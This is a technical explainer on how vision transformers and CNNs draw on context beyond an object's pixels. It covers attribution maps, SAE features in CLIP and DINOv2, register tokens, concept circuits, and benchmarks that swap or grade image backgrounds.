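Covering parts of an image only tests the parts that a researcher thinks to cover. A researcher who has no reason to suspect the lion's eyes would have to try all 192 patches outside a four-patch hotspot, and far more combinations of them. *Attribution* methods reduce the guesswork by working backwards through the model from one activation, such as the open-mouth feature's value at the jaws, and scoring how much each patch contributed to it. If the eyes score highly, the researcher can cover them next.

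Researchers developed most of these methods to explain a model's final answer. To explain a feature, they only have to start from the feature's activation instead of the score for "lion".

### From one number to a score for every patch

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the activation changes when a pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all pixels, and multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives a rough estimate of that pixel's contribution. But a gradient describes only tiny changes. If the eyes have helped raise a feature's activation to its maximum, altering them slightly has no effect, so their gradient is zero even though they contributed.

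*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image, usually black or grey, and fading in the photograph:

$$A(p) = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline, $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the photograph). The method adds up the gradients for pixel $p$ as $\alpha$ increases. The scores of all pixels sum to the activation on the photograph minus the activation on the baseline. The baseline is also a fill, so the choice between black, grey and blur affects the scores.

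Relevance propagation treats the activation as a fixed amount of credit and divides it up layer by layer. A version for convolutional networks by Kim and colleagues shows the principle:

$$R_i = \sum_j \mu_{i \to j}\, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the credit at position $j$ in one layer, and $\mu_{i \to j}$ is the fraction of it that goes to position $i$ in the layer below. The fractions for each $j$ add up to 1, so no credit is lost on the way to the pixels. The method finds each fraction by isolating the part of the vector at $j$ that came from $i$ and measuring how much of the vector's length that part accounts for.

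Attention makes credit harder to divide. The lion's eyes can affect the token at the jaws by supplying information to it or by changing its attention weights for other tokens. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, passes credit back through both routes.

A made-up example shows how these scores can mislead. Let $m$ be 1 when a mouth is visible and 0 otherwise, and define $e$ the same way for eyes. The "both" feature has activation $8me$, so it is active only when a mouth and eyes are both visible. The "either" feature has activation $8m + 8e$, capped at 8, so a mouth or eyes alone will fully activate it.

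| | "Both" feature | "Either" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with mouth and eyes visible | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient times input (mouth, eyes) | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients (mouth, eyes) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Activation with only the mouth visible | 0 | 8 |

The gradient scores add up to twice the activation for the "both" feature and to zero for the "either" feature. Integrated gradients gets the totals right but produces identical scores for the two features. Only showing the mouth alone distinguishes them, because they respond to that crop in opposite ways.

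Han and colleagues collect the scores for one feature in one image into a map, which Kim and colleagues call the instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF:

$$\mathrm{iERF}_k(I) = \big\{\big(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)\big) : p \in I\big\}$$

$A(p \mid z_k, I)$ estimates how much patch $p$ contributed to the activation $z_k$ on image $I$, using whichever attribution method the researcher prefers. An activation map shows where a feature fires, whereas the iERF estimates which patches made it fire. Since $z_k(I)$ is a single number, the researcher has to choose which token's activation to explain. The published examples use the token with the highest activation.

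The iERF also works for features of the class token, for which no crop exists. Kim and colleagues describe a "Green Image" feature whose iERF covers green regions throughout the scene.

For transformers, AttnLRP produces a separate score for each channel of a patch token. When Kim and colleagues need one score per patch, they take the square root of the sum of the squared channel scores, which removes the signs. A patch that suppresses a feature can then score as highly as one that activates it. If food in the picture suppressed the lion feature, the food might be highlighted in the iERF, and a researcher could mistake it for part of what the feature detects.

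### Features in CLIP that fire away from their evidence

Han and colleagues applied the idea to ViT-L/14, a large CLIP transformer, and called their method CaFE, for Causal Feature Explanation. They trained an SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches. Their main example is a feature they named "Despair". In one photograph, it fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, so a crop of that patch would show only floor. The feature's iERF highlights pills spilled elsewhere in the picture.

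Han and colleagues say the "Despair" feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, which would make it a "both" feature. High scores for the pills and the face don't establish this, because an "either" feature could produce the same scores. The paper reports no test with the pills or the face missing.

A layer 22 feature that Kim and colleagues call "Three" is harder to explain with any crop. The patches where it activates most strongly seem arbitrarily placed. In the three photographs they describe, its iERFs highlight three round objects in one, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in the last. A single patch can't show that there are three of something unless it contains the digit. But three photographs are weak evidence for a concept of number, and pictures with two or four dogs would be a better test.

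An iERF can also make an explanation more local. The patches that most strongly activated a "Knight Armor" feature came from scenes with knights, so it was unclear whether the feature responded to the armour or the setting. The iERF was concentrated on the armour's metal.

The "roaring face" feature, which most resembles the invented lion feature, appears only in the abstract of the 2025 paper. Han and colleagues give no map or measurements for it, so it is a plausible example but weak evidence.

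The quantitative evidence comes from insertion tests, which restore patches to a blank image in order of importance. Han and colleagues compared ordering patches by attribution score with ordering them by the feature's own activation at each patch, the usual way of choosing crops. Ordering by attribution recovered the feature's activation faster across the layers. AttnLRP did best, followed closely by integrated gradients, according to the 2026 paper. Attribution had a modest advantage even for features that looked local, so the patches where a feature fires are not always the best ones to show, even when they look right.

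These curves average over features and images, so they don't show how many features gain a lot from attribution and how many gain almost nothing. The blank background also has the usual drawbacks of a fill.

To estimate how common displaced features are, Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 SAE features in every layer and flagged each one whose strongest patches did not match its iERF. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were features of the class token. The share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

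The pattern makes sense because each round of attention can add distant information to a token. The 14% figure is less secure. With 100 features, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 22%. The first 100 features may also be unusual, since some "Matryoshka" SAEs, the type used here, train the earliest features in the dictionary to be the most general. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judging was subjective. They examined one model, and their criterion assumes that the iERFs are correct.

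The review counted only features that fire away from their evidence, but a feature can also depend on context when it fires on part of its evidence. A feature that fires at the jaws and needs both jaws and eyes has an iERF that overlaps its hotspot, so a reviewer could easily have judged it local. The "roaring face" feature might not have been among the 14%. Crops could therefore misrepresent well over 14% of features.

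### Why an attribution map needs an intervention

The 2026 paper kept the method's acronym, now written CAFE, but changed the full name from Causal Feature Explanation to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. Han and colleagues had referred to patches that *causally* drive an activation, while Kim and colleagues refer to "attributional evidence". They conclude that the method generates plausible explanations "rather than claiming formal causal identification".

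The new wording is more accurate because an attribution method divides credit for the activation on one image, while a causal claim is about what would happen on a different image, such as the same photograph without the eyes. For the "both" feature, integrated gradients gives the eyes 4 of the 8 points, but covering the eyes removes all 8.

The insertion test is an intervention, because the model processes altered images. It shows that the ranking is useful on average, but it doesn't confirm the label of any particular feature. It also starts from a blank image, which is different from removing one thing from a complete scene.

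Attribution methods also disagree, and the best one depends on the task. Kim and colleagues used 100 images to compare several ways of tracing how concepts in one layer of ResNet-50 contribute to concepts in a later layer. Integrated gradients did best both in tests that added concepts and in tests that removed them. But when they used it to make pixel maps for the same network's class predictions, its fidelity was −0.016, compared with 0.142 for the best method. Fidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of changing pixels.

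Maps can change even when the model's answer does not. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues altered photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, choosing changes that made the explanation resemble that of a different image while keeping VGG-16's output nearly constant. Some methods' maps of a goldfish photograph no longer showed the goldfish. Kim and colleagues' own method held up best. The experiment shows that a map can look convincing without correctly describing the model. It used deliberate attacks on maps for class predictions, so it doesn't show how stable an ordinary iERF is.

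One response is to build a network in which the pixel contributions are exact. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) combines an SAE with "B-cos" layers, which have no constant terms. Each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix that depends on that input, giving $\tilde{W}(x)\,x$. The matrices from successive layers multiply into one matrix, so a concept's activation, summed over the image, equals the sum of its pixel contributions. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same networks without SAEs.

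To see how much of an image each concept used, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues counted the pixels needed to make up 80% of its contributions. The count varied widely at every depth. A bike-helmet concept in a late layer of a convolutional network used few pixels, while a wood-texture concept in an early layer of a transformer used many. A concept in a late layer therefore doesn't necessarily use more of the image than one in an early layer.

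Even exact contributions don't predict the effect of removing pixels, because the matrix $\tilde{W}(x)$ depends on the whole image. Covering the eyes also changes the contribution of the mouth. Like the retrained networks discussed earlier, these are new models, so their exactness doesn't help explain CLIP.

For an existing model, an iERF is most useful for deciding what to test. In the lion photograph, the researcher could cover the highest-scoring patches outside the hotspot, then instead cover the same number of low-scoring patches. If the activation drops only when the high-scoring patches are covered, it depends on context that the map correctly identified. The researcher could then show the model only the hotspot and those high-scoring patches to test whether the map left out anything important.

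### "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2

The "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire around an object but not on it, come with this kind of test. *Into the Rabbit Hull* studies a mid-sized DINOv2 model through an SAE with 32,000 concepts. To find out which parts of an image a concept needed, the researchers used RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records the activation each time. The score for position $i$ is the average activation over all the masks that left it visible:

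$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}_m\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

Here $f$ is the concept's activation, $x$ is the image and $m$ is a random mask. Each map took 8,000 runs of the model. The animal scored highest, although the concept was active on the tokens around it. A general reaction to covered areas can't easily explain this, because the masks covered object and background in random combinations, so such a reaction should have affected both.

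This is good evidence that such concepts exist, but there is much less evidence about how common they are. The main text reports them across "a wide range of ImageNet classes", and the appendix calls the results consistent and describes a "fundamental computational strategy" of vision transformers. But the examples show only rabbits, foxes and cats. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of classes or concepts tested, or the average drop in activation when the object is covered. The claim about vision transformers in general is based on one DINOv2 model.

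The researchers interpret the concepts as the logical statement "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that this helps classification because the classifier they analysed averages all the patch tokens, so evidence for "rabbit" counts as much in a patch of grass as in a patch showing the rabbit. The evidence could also remain when something hides part of the animal.

The "not the object" half of the statement may have a simpler explanation. Their SAE keeps only about eight concepts active per token. On the rabbit, stronger concepts for ears, fur and eyes could push out a weaker one meaning "there is a rabbit in this picture". On plain grass, that concept would face less competition. It would then seem absent from the rabbit because of the SAE's limit, even if the model represented it everywhere. Reading the concept's value before the SAE discards the weaker ones would help settle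 this.

### Tokens that store information about the whole image

The SAE features that jumped between patches in Ro and colleagues' shift test fired mainly on outlier tokens, also called high-norm tokens because their vectors are unusually long. In earlier tests that Ro and colleagues summarise, a patch's position and pixels were hard to recover from its outlier token, but a single outlier token worked better than an ordinary patch token for classifying the whole image. The model seems to discard the contents of an uninformative patch and reuse its token to store information about the whole image.

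This makes features harder to explain and weakens the model on tasks that need detail, such as labelling every pixel. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding *registers*, a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, where the model can store such information instead. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, start from another remedy, which changes the attention step and needs no extra tokens. They argue that some of the conflict remains because the model processes the class token and the patch tokens with the same weights. When they gave the two types separate normalisation layers, the average segmentation score of a large DINOv2 model rose from 64.5 to 65.6.

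*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that the DINOv2 model with four registers has hundreds of concepts that fire only on registers and just one that fires only on the class token. The register concepts respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style, so there is no natural region of the image to crop for them.

Ro and colleagues use the term *information scope* for how widely a feature gathers evidence. Their measure, the Contextual Dependency Score, turns the result of the shift test into a number:

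$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathcal{N}(M_{j,1}^{(m)}),\, \mathcal{N}(M_{j,2}^{(m)})\big)$$

$M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$ are the maps of feature $j$ in the area that the two windows share, and $\mathcal{N}$ scales each map to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the activation in one map must be moved to match the other. The score averages this distance over $k = 5$ images and divides by $D$, the diagonal of the shared area.

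In the CLIP model with 336-pixel inputs, a typical stable feature scored 0.017, equivalent to moving about half a patch, while a typical unstable one scored 0.32, or more than 10 patches. Most features' scores fell in a peak at the low end, with smaller peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues chose a cutoff by eye for each model, ranging from 0.13 to 0.20. They call features below the cutoff local and those above it global.

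They then removed each group from the patch tokens and trained a simple classifier on what was left.

| CLIP model | Global features | Accuracy with all features | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 29% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 15% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, 336 pixels | 32% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

In the smallest model, the local features clearly matter more. In the 336-pixel model, accuracy was highest without them, so the remaining features must contain plenty of information about what the image shows. Oddly, removing either group from this model improved accuracy. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features may be harder for a simple classifier to use when they are mixed with local ones. Because they trained a new classifier each time, the results show what information the tokens contain, but not what CLIP itself uses.

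The split found in CLIP also appeared in three other families of transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3. In DINOv2, the class token's attention to ordinary tokens shifted by an average of 0.6 patches between the two windows, compared with 7.0 patches for its attention to outlier tokens.

For L/14, the 15% of features that Ro and colleagues call global is close to the 14% that Han and colleagues flagged in layer 22. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different versions of CLIP, different SAEs and different layers, and measured different things. For example, an "Elsewhere" concept that always fires on the same grass would count as local in the shift test but as displaced in the manual review. The shift test measures whether a hotspot stays put, and inferring from this that a feature "gathers evidence from the whole image" relies on the earlier findings about outlier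 tokens.

Those findings are now in dispute. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on registers and on high-norm tokens in layer 8 of the smallest DINOv2 models. They found high-level concepts in the registers, but mostly texture and background structure in the high-norm tokens, which they describe as a "texture sink".

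To measure how much each type mattered, they switched off the five most active features on those tokens and compared the model's representation of the image before and after. Its similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm tokens. But switching off the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so the content of the features can't explain the effect. Varma and colleagues found that replacing one register with its average barely changed the representation, while replacing two abruptly lowered similarity by about 0.50. They conclude that the registers as a group keep the model stable, and that it breaks down when too many are disturbed.

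The texture finding may reflect how Varma and colleagues labelled the features. They asked a vision-language model to describe the patches where each feature fired most strongly. High-norm tokens tend to sit on plain background, so those patches would show texture whatever information the tokens carried. As with the "Despair" feature and its patch of floor, the description fits the patch but may have little to do with the feature. To check the labels, they projected the activations into CLIP's representation space and found a similar grouping, but this does not trace any feature back to its evidence.

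They also defined high-norm tokens as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms. Every model has a top 2.37%, and they note that earlier researchers saw the extreme tokens emerge in much larger versions of DINOv2, so the tokens in their small model may not be the same phenomenon. Computing an iERF for each high-norm feature and then covering the patches the iERF highlights would give more direct evidence about whether these tokens describe their own patch or the scene.

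### Abstract concepts built from concrete cues

"Despair" and "Three" are abstract ideas that a model has to recognise from visible things. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models do this, using icons, which have few elements and almost no background. They hypothesised that models recognise an abstract concept through concrete things that conventionally stand for it, such as fire and an upset face for "angry". They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and had a language model list the visible elements in each icon.

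Instead of tracing an activation straight to the pixels, Ding and colleagues traced it through the features in between. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one of the model's small per-token networks does to its input. The features of a transcoder can therefore replace a step of the computation. To get the strength of the link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, they multiply the activation of $s$ by the rate at which $t$ responds to it:

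$$w_{st} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\, a_s$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations. This is gradient times input again, applied between features instead of between pixels and a feature. Ding and colleagues started from the model's score for a word such as "angry", followed the positive links backwards, and divided the credit among the features at each step. The result is a *circuit*, a network of features leading from the image to the word.

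They examined 3,000 icons in CLIP and repeated the analysis in DINOv2. In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit throughout, but the share for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. For icons that spelled out the word, the route was different and ran from simple visual features to text features. These different routes could explain how one "Three" feature responds both to a group of objects and to a printed digit.

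A feature for fire might contribute to "angry" only because the two often occur together. To test this, three annotators judged 300 of the strongest links and 75 links in which the researchers had swapped the abstract word for another. Among the links on which most annotators agreed, they judged 74.6% of the real ones to be specifically connected to the word, compared with 22.9% of the swapped ones. How often a cue appeared with the word in CLIP's training captions did not explain the links well, since its correlation with the cue's importance in the circuit was only about 0.07.

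Ding and colleagues then tested the circuits by adding random noise to the features on the strongest paths and measuring how much the model's confidence in the correct word fell. Fairly strong noise on the features that carried half the credit reduced the probability of the correct word to about a seventh. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. In the reverse test, keeping only the circuit and 3–4% of the other strongly active features nearly restored the score. A random circuit of the same size failed to do so even when they restored everything outside it.

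This confirms that the traced features matter, but there is no such confirmation yet for the pixels that the iERFs for "Despair" and "Three" highlight. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all the patches, so a circuit can show that a fire feature contributes to "angry", but not which patch the fire is in or whether the fire feature itself depends on the rest of the icon. They also followed only positive links, so a cue that counts against "angry" would not appear in the circuit.

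Icons are an easy case because almost everything in them is there to convey the concept. In a photograph of a frowning person on a floor scattered with pills, the model has to pick out the relevant cues from among furniture, clothing and shadows. Ding and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same kind of circuit does this.

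## Replacing the background around an object

Researchers can test how much a photograph's background affects a model's response by keeping an object's pixels and changing everything else. In the lion photograph, they would keep the whole animal in place and replace the savannah with plain grey, a beach or a library. If the model then responds differently, the cause must be the new background or the seam where the lion meets it.

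The hotspot test keeps only the jaws, while this one also keeps the eyes and nose. A feature that needs the whole face should therefore hardly react to the new background, and one that depends on the grass should react strongly. This test examines less of the context, but it can use existing datasets in which people have outlined hundreds of thousands of objects.

### The object's description and the model's answer

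Researchers can measure how a new background affects the model's internal description of the object, meaning the vectors at the patches the object covers, or its prediction, such as a class name or a bounding box. If the description changes, information from the surroundings has reached the object's patches. The prediction may change for the same reason, but the model also uses patches outside the object to make it, so a new background can change the prediction without changing the description. The description can also change without changing the predicted class, as long as the right class keeps the highest score.

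Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, measured both in LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, two models that answer questions about images. They showed the models 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, each in its full scene and on plain grey. For each patch entirely inside an object, they compared the vectors from the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for those at right angles. The average was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. These values are hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated patches would be, but the background clearly affected the object's patches in both models.

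When the background was removed, LLaVA's accuracy at choosing the object's name from eight options rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the background distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. Some of LLaVA's gain may also come from removing the other objects in the scene, which makes it obvious which object the question is about. Either way, the change in the description did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

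### The Keyhole Aperture Probe

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, designed the Keyhole Aperture Probe to measure how much an object's description depends on its surroundings. The model processes a photograph and produces a grid of vectors. Meivar and Avidan average the vectors inside the object's outline and scale the result to a length of 1, which gives the object's *descriptor*:

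$$v(I, M) = \mathrm{norm}\big(\mathrm{pool}_{M}\, f(I)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M$ is the outline and $f$ is the model. The researchers then search for the closest match among about 845,000 descriptors of objects in other photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A search succeeds if the match belongs to the same category, for example if the closest match for a toaster is another toaster. They ran about 3,200 searches, 40 for each of 80 categories.

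Next, they turn everything outside the outline grey and search again. They widen the visible area by 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 pixels, as if enlarging a keyhole, until the whole photograph is visible. The model receives more context each time, but they always average over the original outline. The background's own vectors therefore never enter the descriptor, and the background can affect it only by changing the vectors inside the object. They summarise the result as *retention*:

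$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy with only the object visible}}{\text{accuracy with the full image}}$$

Retention ranged from 28% to 67% across ten models. The table shows seven of them, and its last two columns give retention for the smallest and largest thirds of the objects.

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy, object only | Accuracy, full image | Retention | Small objects | Large objects |
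|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | Unlabelled images | 59.3% | 88.2% | 67% | 30% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Labelled images | 45.0% | 68.2% | 66% | 24% | 92% |
| ViT-L | Labelled images | 44.2% | 75.1% | 59% | 22% | 90% |
| MAE ViT-L | Predicting hidden patches | 13.7% | 24.1% | 57% | 33% | 72% |
| SigLIP2-L | Images with captions | 40.7% | 81.2% | 50% | 18% | 84% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Unlabelled images | 18.0% | 56.0% | 32% | 18% | 47% |
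| EVA-02-MIM | Predicting hidden patches | 18.5% | 66.3% | 28% | 4% | 54% |

MAE's 57% is misleading because the model's accuracy is very low even with the full image, so it has little to lose. Resolution also affects the comparison. DINOv2-G divides the image into 37 by 37 patches and EVA-02-MIM divides it into 16 by 16, so EVA-02-MIM has fewer vectors to average for a small object.

Object size mattered more than the choice of model. Averaged over all ten models, retention was 20% for small objects, 42% for medium ones and 80% for large ones, and people show the same pattern. One likely reason is that a small object is mostly edge. All four patches of a two-by-two object border the background, compared with 28 of the 64 patches of an eight-by-eight object. A typical hotspot is only a few patches wide, so the small-object figures are probably more relevant to someone choosing crops.

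ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, and its descriptors depend on context even without self-attention. A receptive field that covers much of the image is evidently enough. ConvNeXt-L retained 7 percentage points more than ViT-L, and Meivar and Avidan found a similar gap (56.2% against 48.9%) between smaller versions that they matched for size, resolution and training data. They tested no other family of convolutional networks, so the advantage may be particular to ConvNeXt.

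Showing a thin ring of background around the object hardly helped. In one count, hiding the background made 987 successful searches fail, and 984 of these still failed when five pixels around the object were visible. The useful evidence must lie further out, so adding a small margin to a crop probably won't capture it.

### What retention does and does not measure

The gallery contains only complete photographs, so a toaster on grey has to match toasters whose descriptors carry traces of a kitchen. A retention of 67% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the description comes from the object. A model might produce similar descriptors for all isolated toasters and still fail this test. Masking the gallery as well would show whether that happens. Meivar and Avidan left it unmasked because search systems often compare a masked object with ordinary photographs. They present retention as a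 measure of how much matching performance remains in that setting, and don't claim that the model cannot represent an isolated object.

They also trained a simple classifier to name the category from the descriptor. DINOv2-G kept 66% of its accuracy, almost the same as in the search, so the result doesn't depend on nearest-neighbour search. But the mismatch remains, because they trained the classifier on descriptors of objects in full images.

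The descriptors also encoded the grey background itself, so the model represented a bench on grey partly as an object with nothing around it. For the DINOv2-G searches that failed without context, the descriptor's similarity to the average for its own category fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Its similarity to objects photographed against plain backgrounds fell only from 0.40 to 0.31, so it ended up slightly closer to these objects than to its own category. A third of the wrong matches were kites, which people mostly photograph against an empty sky.

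Other fills gave different amounts of retention but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Using a blurred version of the real background raised DINOv2-G's retention from 67% to 76% and that of its successor, DINOv3-L, from 60% to 72%. When Meivar and Avidan instead shuffled the background's pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout, retention was 63% for DINOv2-G and 55% for DINOv3-L. The models were therefore using the coarse layout that survives blurring.

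In one control without artificial fill, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects from INSTRE, a dataset for finding the same object in different pictures, into random COCO scenes. All ten models became less accurate, with retention between 60% and 94%, and eight of them lost at least as much accuracy as they did with grey backgrounds. Grey therefore can't cause the whole effect, although a random scene can also mislead a model, as it does people.

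Retention also depends on the task. On ILIAS, another collection for finding a particular object, DINOv2-G retained 98% of its accuracy and DINO ViT-S/8 only 20%. The ILIAS gallery holds 4,653 images, which leaves far fewer chances for a wrong match than 845,000 descriptors do. The usefulness of context may matter more, since a kitchen helps identify an object as a toaster but does little to show which toaster it is. Some of the accuracy lost in the category search therefore came from legitimate use of context, and Meivar and Avidan stress that the probe measures dependence on context, not whether that dependence is a fault.

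Models can also learn to depend less on context. Meivar and Avidan added a small set of trainable weights, under 0.4% of the total, to three of the transformers. For each of 25,000 training images, the original model received the object with a wide surround and the modified model received it with a tighter one. Training made the two models' descriptions more similar. Retention rose from 60% to 64% in ViT-L, from 46% to 51% in SigLIP2-L and from 28% to 44% in EVA-02-MIM, and accuracy on full images did not fall. Full-image search on INSTRE improved for all three. A control that used ordinary crops, flips and colour changes instead of the two surrounds helped much less and sometimes made results worse. Like the bird classifiers that Sacha and colleagues retrained, the original models evidently used more context than they needed.

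### From matching backgrounds to graded ones

Tests that measure a model's predictions are older. In 2021, Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry introduced ImageNet-9, which separates and recombines the objects and backgrounds of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, cite it as evidence that models can classify images from the background alone. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, object that such benchmarks sort backgrounds into a few coarse groups, such as those that fit the object and those that don't, so they cannot show how recognition changes for backgrounds that fall in between.

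Their own benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, grades the mismatch. Bersch and colleagues erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes by inpainting, checking each result by eye because automatic inpainting often left remnants of the object. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. To measure how related two classes are, they used the last layer of a trained classifier, which holds one list of weights per class. Classes that look alike or mean similar things tend to have similar weights. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

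$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two lists of weights. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the object that used to be there. On a background that once held a hen, other birds come first.

The first experiments tested objects and backgrounds separately. With objects on black, white or random noise, six representative models lost about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs, and the choice of background made little difference. These losses seem mild compared with those in the Keyhole Aperture Probe, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object, while many COCO objects are small.

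Given only the backgrounds, the same six models chose the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Across all 35 models in the study, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, nearly nine times as many as expected by chance.

For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds to make 953,862 composites. All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 furthest, averaging 14.5. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and a CLIP model, so the drop isn't limited to one architecture or type of training.

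One objection to composites is that some objects are harder to recognise, or end up smaller or nearer the edge. Size and position barely varied with distance, but the difficulty of individual objects mattered more. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the general difficulty of each cut-out and background, the average drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained clear in every model.

### Backgrounds and distance measures that reverse the trend

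The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues correlated distance with accuracy for each background, and found that accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 and rise on 76. Each correlation used only 20 points, so some of the weaker reversals could be chance, but chance is a harder explanation to accept for the 25 backgrounds with a correlation above 0.5.

The steepest declines came mostly from natural scenes such as fields, rivers and snow. Reversals were more common with tables, walls, yards and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create narrower expectations, while almost anything can turn up on a table. They did not test this, and they say the cause is unclear. One or two replacement backgrounds are therefore not enough to test a feature, because a lion on a beach and a lion on a carpet could give opposite results.

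The trend also depends on how relatedness is measured. Bersch and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of three models that had not contributed to the original measure, DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, and used those classifiers to calculate distances between classes. Accuracy again declined, by 8 to 12 points. When they instead measured the similarity between DINOv2's representations of photographs from two classes, accuracy first fell and then rose to slightly above its starting point. Distances in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, gave a similar U-shape.

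So recognition gets worse as the object and background get farther apart in the space that classifiers use to distinguish classes, but this may not hold for other senses of "unrelated". Classifiers were used both to define the measure and to test its effect, which could make the result circular. However, accuracy also fell by an average of 13.3 points among the 21 models from families that weren't used to define the measure.

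### Found in the patches, lost in the answer

Bersch and colleagues ran 75,000 composites through ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, to see what goes wrong inside the model. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final classifier to every patch token as if that token were the summary of the image. This gives each of the 196 patches its own class name.

In 14.1% of the composites, at least 20 patches predicted the right class but the model's answer was wrong. These cases, which Bersch and colleagues call "found-but-lost", make up about a third of all errors. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of them, usually in second place. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object while the class token, which provides the answer, moved away from it.

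In found-but-lost cases, the patches assigned to the runner-up class often formed a tighter cluster than those assigned to the winner. When this happened, Bersch and colleagues swapped the top two answers, provided the scores were close and the two classes were not too similar. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same images, which inflates the gain. With the same thresholds, accuracy in four other transformers rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

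Found-but-lost cases show that a background can change the answer while evidence for the object survives in the patches. But most of the decline with distance came from composites in which the lens found the object in few patches or none. There, the new background seems to have affected the patches themselves, although the lens can only find evidence in the form the final classifier uses.

When the model answered correctly and most patches favoured the object, it predicted the object's class at about 142 of the 196 patches. The pasted objects covered only about a tenth of the picture on average, or about 20 patches, so most of the patches where the model predicted the object showed background. A researcher who looked for a "lion" feature by collecting the patches where the model predicts a lion could therefore end up with many crops of bookshelves or sand.

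### Objects inferred from their surroundings

If background patches can carry information about an object, the surroundings might also suggest an object that isn't there. The 13.3% accuracy on empty backgrounds is good evidence that they do, at least in the prediction. A reef or a bird table, for example, narrows down which object was probably in the photo.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, found a related effect in models' internal summaries of an image. They erased concepts from the summary vector and checked whether the predicted class changed. For some photographs of ships, the class stayed the same when they erased every concept on their list except "harbour". The same was true for some photographs of deer when they kept only "forest" from the list.

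However, those photographs still showed the ships and deer, so the result is not evidence that a model inferred a missing object. The measure of a concept is also imprecise. Canizales and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the image's vector and a vector for the concept's name. Related words have similar vectors, so an image vector that stays similar to "harbour" may also stay somewhat similar to "ship".

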